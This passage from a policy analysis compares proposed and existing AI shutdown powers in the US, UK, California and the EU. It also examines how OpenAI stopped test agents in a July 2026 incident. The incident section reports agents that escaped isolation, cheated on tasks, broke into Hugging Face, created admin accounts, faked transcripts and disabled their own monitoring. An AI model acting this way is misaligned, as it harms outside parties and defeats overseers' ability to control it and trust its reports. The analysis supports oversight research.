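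The *CyberScoop* article is also wrong about what prompted the bill. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, but the text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated 13 July. Unless the sponsors were told about the incident privately beforehand, it cannot have shaped the wording, although it may well explain why they introduced the bill two days after the disclosure. The June order against Anthropic did come before the draft.

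The sponsors say their bill addresses the problems both events caused. Yet the June order would be hard to justify under it, because the Fable 5 jailbreak was found in testing and nobody has publicly linked it to deaths, large losses or a loss of control. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so if the Secretary of Homeland Security had no grounds for an order, the Commerce Department could still send another letter like the one in June without following any of the new procedure.

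### From the order to the court

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system was doing), notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Keeping the weights would let investigators study the model and let the company restart it later. The bill's only deadline is "as soon as practicable".

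If the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to petition for reconsideration. The model stays off in the meantime because a petition does not suspend the order. If the company files at the deadline, the Secretary has until noon on the following Monday to decide. The bill treats a failure to answer by then as a refusal, so the Secretary can reject an objection to their own order without giving a reason.

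The company also has 60 days to ask the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order. The bill does not require it to petition the Secretary first, so it could go to court on the Monday afternoon. However, the bill sets no timetable or standard for the court's review of the Secretary's decision, and it does not specify whether the judges may pause the order during the review.

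This is more procedure than Anthropic got in June, but the bill does not settle how a shutdown ends. An order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no test that a company can meet to have it lifted. It also gives customers no right of petition, so a small firm such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, would need another legal basis for its challenge. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

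A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For other violations, such as failing to maintain the four capabilities, the maximum is $2 million a day. These are not large sums for the biggest developers. According to a securities filing that *Fortune* reported in November, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so the larger fine would take about 11% of its revenue. If an order stopped a model that earned more than $20 million a day, the company might lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines for refusing.

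For a company that barely meets the $500 million threshold, the same fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. A fine set as a share of revenue would pressure both companies more equally.

The government's one stronger remedy would be for the Secretary to refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the law. Few companies would openly defy a judge. If one did, cutting off its electricity would be a poor fallback. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. They add that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. If a private firm refuses to act, they see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown. The Secretary's order would therefore work quickly only if the company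 cooperated.

### What supporters and critics expect

The bill's supporters include Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and ARI's president, Brad Carson. Steinhauser says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Carson thinks nobody should deploy an advanced model without a reliable off switch. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, backs the bill as a first step. Its U.S. director, Connor Leahy, wants further action to address the risk that superintelligent AI causes human extinction.

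In June, Anthropic took two models offline within hours using controls it already had, which makes the gap look smaller for public services. But this shows little about whether a developer could find and stop every copy in its own research systems, where a legal duty might add more. The sponsors also cite polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Those voters may not support letting one cabinet member order a shutdown, which is the more contentious half of the bill.

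Critics worry that the switch would become a target. The *CyberScoop* article compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The article acknowledges that a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk, rather than the secrecy of messages as the Clipper Chip did.

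A more important difference is that under H.R. 9917 the company's own engineers would carry out the Secretary's order, and the government would have no direct access to the controls. An attacker who wanted to shut down a large model can already target the controls those engineers use. The bill would add to the danger mainly if companies responded by replacing several separate controls with a single fast one.

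TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports such a law in principle but warns in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that criminals might steal the switch, hold it for ransom or fake an order to use it. Digital signatures would make an order very hard to fake, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to sign orders digitally or companies to check the signatures.

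Other critics worry more about what depends on the model. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists imagine an AI system that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. They argue that a mandatory kill switch would not solve that problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. Resilience is worth having with or without a kill switch. Their scenario is a good reason to put the switch out of the AI system's reach, which the bill does not require, but not to reject a switch altogether.

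The concern about banks, water companies and other infrastructure that relies on a model is harder to dismiss. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rule on capabilities, but the section on emergency orders requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. It does not mention who needs the system at the time, and users would learn of the order only after the Secretary had given it. Congress could fix the emergency section fairly easily by requiring the Secretary to look for the least disruptive action that would work.

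Finding the right way to stop an AI incident may be difficult. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that officials have to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. If an agent escapes without its deployer noticing, stopping it may take several switches controlled by different parties. An order under H.R. 9917 goes only to the covered company at issue, so it would not reach a small hosting firm whose servers were running a stolen copy of a model.

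Another worry is that the law could deter foreign customers. The *CyberScoop* article asks which government would want to run American agents under it. According to *Politico*, Reuters reported the day before the bill was introduced that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on U.S. technology. A statute with that name would make their job harder, although the June letter had already shown foreign customers that Washington could cut them off without such a law.

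In the *Lawfare* article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers' plans for kill switches in general leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the person in charge, but the other two criticisms fully apply to it. The bill never defines "shut down", and the incidents it covers range from a mass-casualty disaster to an agent that edits its own spending limit.

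### Anthropic's draft and the choice of who goes first

Anthropic, the company targeted in June, wants a court to decide before the government can stop a model. On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the company had shared the bill with a small number of congressional offices and that the bill did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law.

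The 45-day limit below comes from Rijo (2026), *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, and the location of the court comes from The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). All the other terms come from Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
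|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge in Washington, on a petition from the Commerce Department |
| What the government must establish | That a covered incident has occurred | A foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control |
| Minimum harm | 10 deaths or $100 million for one kind of incident; none for the others | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
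| When a court becomes involved | After the order, if the company asks | Before the order |
| How long the stop lasts | No limit | 45 days |
| Other federal agencies | Keep their existing powers | May not suspend a model |

Anthropic's draft is weaker than H.R. 9917 on some points but has advantages on others. Its test covers future harm, so a judge could block a model before it had hurt anyone, even before its release. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent. The 45-day limit would also prevent an order from continuing just because nobody had lifted it.

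But the government would find it very hard to win. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from an independent evaluator's findings. The judge would then decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. This is a serious flaw, because a court can hardly weigh the two risks fairly if the law requires it to consider only one.

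Hashim argues that the draft could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Besides ruling out export controls as a way to do this, it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that sets standards for the outside evaluators who check AI companies. Cimino has since conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

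The events of June help explain why Anthropic would want a judge involved. A mistaken order would also be expensive. H.R. 9917 allows seven days for a petition and a reply. At $185 million a day, an order that stopped all of Anthropic's models for that long would put about $1.3 billion of revenue at stake. Stopping one model would put proportionately less at stake.

The case for acting before a hearing is that some harms would continue during the delay. A model could keep breaking into hospital networks while lawyers argued, for example. Involving a judge need not take weeks, since American courts can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. The greater obstacle in Anthropic's draft is how much the government would have to prove. In the first hours of an incident, officials may know that a system is out of control but be unable to show that it threatens 50 people or $1 billion.

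Whether a court should review an order before or after it takes effect probably depends on what the government wants to stop. When a model is already doing damage, an immediate order makes sense if it lapses unless a judge confirms it within a few days. When officials only fear what a model might do, there is usually time to persuade a court first, especially if the developer agrees to delay the release until then. Neither bill makes this distinction. H.R. 9917 lets the Secretary's order stand indefinitely unless the company wins in court, while Anthropic's draft requires officials to prove their case before they can interrupt even an attack in progress.

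### Where the bill stands

H.R. 9917 went to committee when Lieu and Moran introduced it, and the official record lists no later version. In August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass it before the end of the year. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing on 12 November, list it among several recent proposals, including a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Kean. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9917 before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

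## Shutdown powers in Britain, California and the European Union

H.R. 9917 would make the company that runs a model responsible for stopping it. By contrast, a British proposal would let a minister shut down data centres, a Californian bill would have required developers to be able to halt a model even during training, and EU law lets the European Commission take a model off the EU market.

### The British proposal

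Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for organisations that run essential services, such as energy and water companies, and extends those rules to data centres. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a clause on AI emergencies. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven co-sponsors, among them Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members. Sobel's clause would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State, a senior minister, "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of the AI systems it uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

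- There is a security or operational compromise of a network or information system that the rules protect.
- An AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the AI system was acting on its own.
- The compromise has a reasonable likelihood of causing large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

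The minister could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but only after something had gone wrong. For example, if an AI agent had broken into a water company's control system but not yet touched the pumps, the minister could order a shutdown, because the system would already be compromised and serious harm would be likely. The minister could not order one if the agent had only shown in a test that it could break into such systems.

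The clause covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so it wouldn't cover a secret research model, which also may not have compromised anything. The wording therefore doesn't support Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI and whom TechRound quotes as writing that the clause would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The minister would only have to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including superintelligent AI.

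The clause is stronger on preparation. The regulations would have to make data-centre operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises. Operators who broke these rules would commit an offence. H.R. 9917 does not require exercises, which might reveal that only one engineer has the right password or that the servers restart automatically after someone turns them off.

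The clause provides only that regulations "may" confer the powers, so passing it would not by itself create a kill switch. A government that disliked the idea could choose not to write the regulations.

### Parliament and the courts

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would have to approve the order, and it would have no expiry date.

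The High Court's role is narrower than early reports suggested. In the text on Parliament's website, the notice to operators and their right to go to court belong to an enforcement power that is separate from the shutdown power. Officials could use it to close premises or turn off systems themselves if they reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the preparation rules or might be about to. They would then have to give the operator written reasons, and the operator could ask the court to cancel the measures or award compensation. TechRound, summarising *Computer Weekly*, reported that operators would get notice before a shutdown where possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court.

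The clause provides no such right against the minister's shutdown order. An operator could still seek judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision. But judges would mainly consider whether the order was lawful, not whether it was wise, and would be much less likely to award compensation.

MPs debated Sobel's clause on 16 June, four days after Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, replied that the Bill already let the Secretary of State give directions to a regulated organisation if an actual or threatened compromise of its systems created a national security risk. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026) quotes him as saying that such a direction could require the organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model". He also agreed to meet Sobel. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience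 (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted on three amendments that day, none of which was Sobel's clause.

Narayan was partly right. The government's power is wider than Sobel's in one way, because the threat of a compromise is enough to trigger it. The Bill also regulates data centres, so they could receive directions. But the direction in Narayan's example would protect an organisation only if its own AI model were the problem. If a criminal used a rented model to attack a water company, ordering the company to isolate its own model would not affect the criminal's.

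Whether a direction can go this far is also less clear than Narayan implied. In February the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick proposed adding a power to make organisations remove, disable or modify hardware and software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), so he evidently doubted that the Bill already contained one. A direction also achieves little if the operator has no quick way to carry it out. According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, the Bill had no adequate framework for safely shutting down compromised AI systems.

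Three members of the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, then proposed a tougher version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). This version would extend the preparation rules to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, with up to two years in prison for breaking them. Its new paragraph on penalties changed the numbering, but the cross-references stayed the same, so the duty to tell operators about the High Court mistakenly refers to the penalties instead of the power to close premises.

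Clement-Jones separately proposed that the AI Security Institute, the government's model-testing body, should be able to make a company suspend an advanced AI system that fails the institute's safety standards. The institute could do this if the system's capabilities posed a material risk to essential services, even if nothing had happened yet. Ministers would have to provide for the company to receive notice, make representations and appeal. This seems to suit a model that is dangerous but has not done any damage better than Sobel's clause does, because there is time to test the model and hear the company's side.

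The government instead tabled an amendment on 19 October intended to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules and a consultation are to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Such inspections could give a minister much of the evidence needed before ordering a shutdown, but they would not stop a model already causing harm.

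### A model that runs in several countries

Suppose a developer runs a model in data centres in Slough, Dublin and Virginia, and somebody is using it to break into British hospitals' networks. The minister orders the Slough data centre to shut down. The developer's software then sends Slough's share of the requests to Dublin and Virginia, as it would after a power failure, so the attack might pause for only a few seconds.

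The minister could instead order the shutdown of the AI system itself, but someone would have to make the developer obey. Sobel's version puts duties only on data-centre operators, while the Lords version adds AI companies. The Bill already applies to firms that provide relevant services in Britain, wherever they are based, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Yet British officials can close premises and turn off machines only in Britain. A foreign developer would probably cooperate if it had many British customers, but might not if it had no British business.

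Even a cooperative developer might block only British accounts. Hospitals that used the model to defend themselves would lose it, while an attacker with an account in Brazil could keep using it. To stop the attack, the developer would have to close the attacker's account or, if it could not identify the account, stop the model everywhere. A British minister can ask an American company to do that, but would find it much harder to compel the company than the U.S. Commerce Department did in June.

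Smith points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. In the June debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 as a reason to worry about this dependence. The American government can take away a model that British hospitals rely on. The British government might also be unable to stop a model that was attacking those hospitals. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. More computing power in Britain would give a minister more machines to switch off, but it would not help against a model running abroad.

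### What else is in the building

Shutting down a data centre stops everything running in it, which at a large cloud company may include far more than AI. Onwurah told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, and that the National Health Service and the tax authority are tied into multi-year cloud agreements, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

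A data centre might have 20,000 servers, of which 1,000 run the dangerous model. The others hold a hospital's patient records, a bank's payment system and several hundred company websites. If the minister closes the building to stop the model, the other 19,000 servers stop too. The bank may have a second copy of its system running elsewhere and lose only a few minutes. If the hospital has only last night's backup, it might work on paper for days while its staff rebuild the system somewhere else.

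Restarting could take even longer, because Sobel's clause would require the operator to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another before the data centre could resume operations. The clause applies to the whole data centre, so the hospital might have to wait for an investigation into a model it had never used.

The shutdown could cause the kind of emergency it was meant to prevent, since the clause lists large-scale disruption to essential services as a catastrophe. Yet the minister would not have to find out who else depended on the building, or limit the order to the AI system if that would be enough. The special right to go to the High Court belongs to the operator or provider, so the hospital could not use it.

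The preparation rules could remove much of this danger by requiring operators to be able to isolate one customer's machines. Cloud companies can already suspend a single account. A company that rents out space for other firms' servers can often cut one customer's power or network connection, but it may not know what those servers are running, so the minister would need to know which customer to name. Sobel told MPs that some data centres specialise in AI. Closing one of those would mostly interrupt other AI work, although a hospital might depend on some of it.

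Completely shutting down a building that also houses other customers' servers is hard to justify unless nobody can work out which machines are running the AI system, or the system has spread to those customers' servers. Even then, it would probably be wiser to cut the building's network connection first. This would interrupt the same outside services but leave the machines running, so engineers could save data and look for the AI system before turning anything off.

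### California's "full shutdown"

California's legislature passed a different kind of shutdown rule, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, along with some modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and all modified versions that the developer controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

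SB 1047 differs from the other proposals by including training. H.R. 9917's list of required capabilities does not mention training, and Sobel's clause applies only if an AI system already in use causes damage.

California's SB 1047 would have required each developer to write a safety plan that set out when it would carry out a full shutdown, and the developer's own staff would have made the decision. The state's Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke the law and asked a judge for an injunction, which is a much slower way to stop a model than a kill switch. The bill gave the government no access to such a switch, although the attorney Andrellos Mitchell describes it in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* as an attempt to require kill switches that the government could access.

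SB 1047 handled collateral harm better than the British clause. It would have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The developer would also have been shutting down its own model rather than a data centre housing other people's servers.

The fiercest objections concerned copies that the developer did not control. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if they feared that somebody could shut it down. The bill that reached the governor avoided this problem by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. But this left it open to Mitchell's general objection to kill switches, that people can copy and modify a model's weights beyond any one party's reach. A developer could have met the full-shutdown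 requirement while thousands of downloaded copies kept running.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

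Newsom's reasons support covering different models, and he did not argue that developers should be unable to stop them. His reasons are weaker as objections to the shutdown duty than to the rest of the bill, because a switch works best on a very large model in its developer's own data centres. Extending the duty to smaller models, which anyone with modest equipment can run, would achieve less.

Newsom turned to outside experts after the veto, including Li, who helped lead a group that published its report in June 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it does not require a kill switch.

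Newsom took up the subject again in September 2026. *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (Chen, 2026) reports that a new executive order calls for an expert panel to develop AI safety measures. A governor can use such an order to direct state agencies, but requiring private developers to build a switch would almost certainly take a new law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will probably have to decide what to do with the panel's advice. They will also face the question of who decides when to use the switch, which SB 1047 left to developers. Congress could take that decision away from them, as Anthropic's draft bill would.

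### Taking a model off the European market

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products.

The Commission would normally start by asking the developer for documents. If the documents did not settle the matter, it could evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning the Commission of a risk. The Commission may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

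Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to withdrawing a model from the market, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the law sets a lower bar for the more drastic measure. In practice the Commission would want an evaluation anyway, because the developer could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which require such measures to be proportionate.

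A developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, although the Commission can act sooner in urgent cases. If the developer refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. These fines give developers a strong reason to comply, but the Commission has no switch of its own to use if they refuse.

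Withdrawing a model from the market is also different from switching it off. If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of the model in Slough, Dublin and Virginia, the developer would have to stop supplying it to customers in the EU. It could keep serving Americans, probably even from the machines in Dublin, because the law concerns where a company offers the model and not where the chips are. The British clause, by contrast, would stop machines in Britain, whoever was using them, but not machines elsewhere.

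An EU withdrawal would be easier to carry out than the American order in June because it would depend on customers' location, not their nationality. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had already delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Because a withdrawal would be limited by location, it would be unlikely to take a model offline worldwide, but it would also do little against an attacker outside Europe.

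The distinction between withdrawal and recall matters mainly for models that customers have downloaded. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from the organisations using it or disabling its use. It doesn't define either term for models. If the same meanings apply, withdrawing an open-weight model would stop new downloads from the developer, while a recall would also have to deal with copies already on other companies' computers, and the developer may not know who has them.

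### The stop button in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act puts a switch much closer to the user. It covers high-risk AI systems, including software for ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness or controlling parts of critical infrastructure. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The grocery wholesaler's ordering agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a program that the wholesaler used to screen job applicants would.

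Pressing the button would stop the wholesaler's use of the screening program and leave the underlying model running for everyone else. It would do little harm to bystanders, and the wholesaler would not need to prove anything to a court or a minister first. But the button would not help if the program rejected good applicants for months without an obvious error, because the wholesaler's staff would have to recognise that something was wrong before they pressed it.

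The meaning of "safe state" depends on the system. For the screening program, it might be enough to stop rejecting people and pass the remaining applications to a human. For software that balances an electricity grid, the designer would have to arrange for an operator or a simpler control system to take over.

Suppliers do not have to comply yet. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but a change to the Act that took effect in July postponed the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

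## How OpenAI stops its own agents

Most of the legal powers described so far would achieve little unless the company could stop its own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop models it was still testing. Its staff began stopping the agents five and a half hours after an alert and took another ten days to find and shut down the last known version of the main model.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had turned off some safeguards to see their full abilities. The models ran as agents in an environment that OpenAI believed it had cut off from the internet. Some tasks were probably impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Without being told to, they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers or find out how OpenAI would score them.

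*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel they had improvised. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The dates below come from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
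|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet and leave each other messages. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off. The staff on call link it to the test and advise that there is no need to stop it. |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials. Tests resume on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
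| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19 July | An alert goes off at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the test runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI prevents the test from starting again, and connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives, and locks away their weights. |

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the attack on its systems, using its own security team and AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Many of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

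The alert on 19 July was about a separate intrusion, into OpenAI's own research systems. Before staff began stopping the runs, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before staff began stopping the runs.

Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. On 20 July, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

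OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to act. The people who handled the 5 July alert did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen some of them in May. On 27 June the right people were looking at the relevant test and let it continue. A better switch would not have helped that day, because nobody wanted to use one. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

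This account of the response depends almost entirely on OpenAI. METR's investigators had six days on the company's premises and more than a thousand transcripts, but they could examine only a period that OpenAI chose, ending on 13 July. The intrusion of 19 July and OpenAI's handling of it were outside their remit. In a letter to the company on 9 September, U.S. Senator Blumenthal (2026) alleged that the agents' campaign was broader than OpenAI had disclosed and included hijacking public websites.

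### What OpenAI told Congress

In August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members of Congress in asking OpenAI for the logs and an explanation (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI's reply is often dated 2 September, as in The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), but Casar (2026), writing back on 2 September, dates it to 31 August.

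OpenAI told lawmakers in a letter that it was building "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. It also promised to monitor more closely the tools agents use and the steps they take. For much of the detail, it referred lawmakers to documents it had already published, which describe the procedure more fully.

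OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the earliest of them, describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the agent did and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

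Most alerts notify security and research staff. The most severe ones, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page them at any hour, and they may end the experiment immediately. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

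The most important change is that staff on call who are unsure now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. But the company still only "expects" them to pause, and the same staff decide what counts as conclusive.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company has since built to stop research models. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, whereas the American AI Kill Switch Act would only require a company to obey an order "as soon as practicable". If the system itself fails, the models it controls stop too, much as they would with a dead man's switch. An accidental failure could therefore interrupt a lot of research, which is probably an acceptable tradeoff for unreleased models.

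When the switch takes 35 seconds, nearly all of the delay comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported in late September that another agent had reached the internet from a training environment and run for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. The two 30-minute targets add up to an hour, so if they were already in force, either monitoring was slow to flag the problem or someone missed a target.

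OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different.

An alarm also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. It's not obvious how to reconcile these findings, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

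It is also unclear who decides that a stopped model can run again. OpenAI restored its research work case by case after July, and has promised clearer rules about who can approve a restart. Casar complained that the company had not released the logs, said how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access, or confirmed whether it had shared information with law enforcement. Congress could request this information, but OpenAI could decline to provide it.

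### What can happen in 30 minutes

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential settings. By 05:04, working credentials for Hugging Face's systems were on the agents' message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them. If an alert had gone off at 04:38 and the staff had used their full half hour to check it, they would have paused the agents at 05:08, four minutes too late.

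Attacks can also involve too many steps for a person to follow. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers over four and a half days, an average of roughly 80 every half hour. METR's team relied heavily on AI to analyse its transcripts because there was so much to read. A person who has just been woken up is unlikely to establish *conclusively* within 30 minutes that an alert like this is false, so applying the rule honestly should lead to many pauses.

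Whether to pause first and check afterwards depends largely on what a false alarm costs. Suppose a test has 1,000 agents running and each uses $20 of computing power an hour. A half-hour pause wastes $10,000 of computing power. Suppose also that waiting half an hour to act on a real alert would let the agents do $2 million of damage to another company. Pausing immediately is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 200 alerts is real, so it would make sense to pause every time even if 99 out of 100 alerts were false.

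If the agents can't resume where they left off, stopping them for a false alarm after 40 hours of work destroys all their progress, at a cost of $800,000. If the alert is real, the run would be stopped half an hour later anyway, so the progress is lost needlessly only when the alert is false. Stopping immediately then makes sense only if the alert has at least a 29% chance of being real. Being able to freeze and resume a run may therefore matter more than stopping it a few seconds sooner. It would also make staff less reluctant to press the button.

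OpenAI has accepted much larger burdens than these. It estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%. It also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

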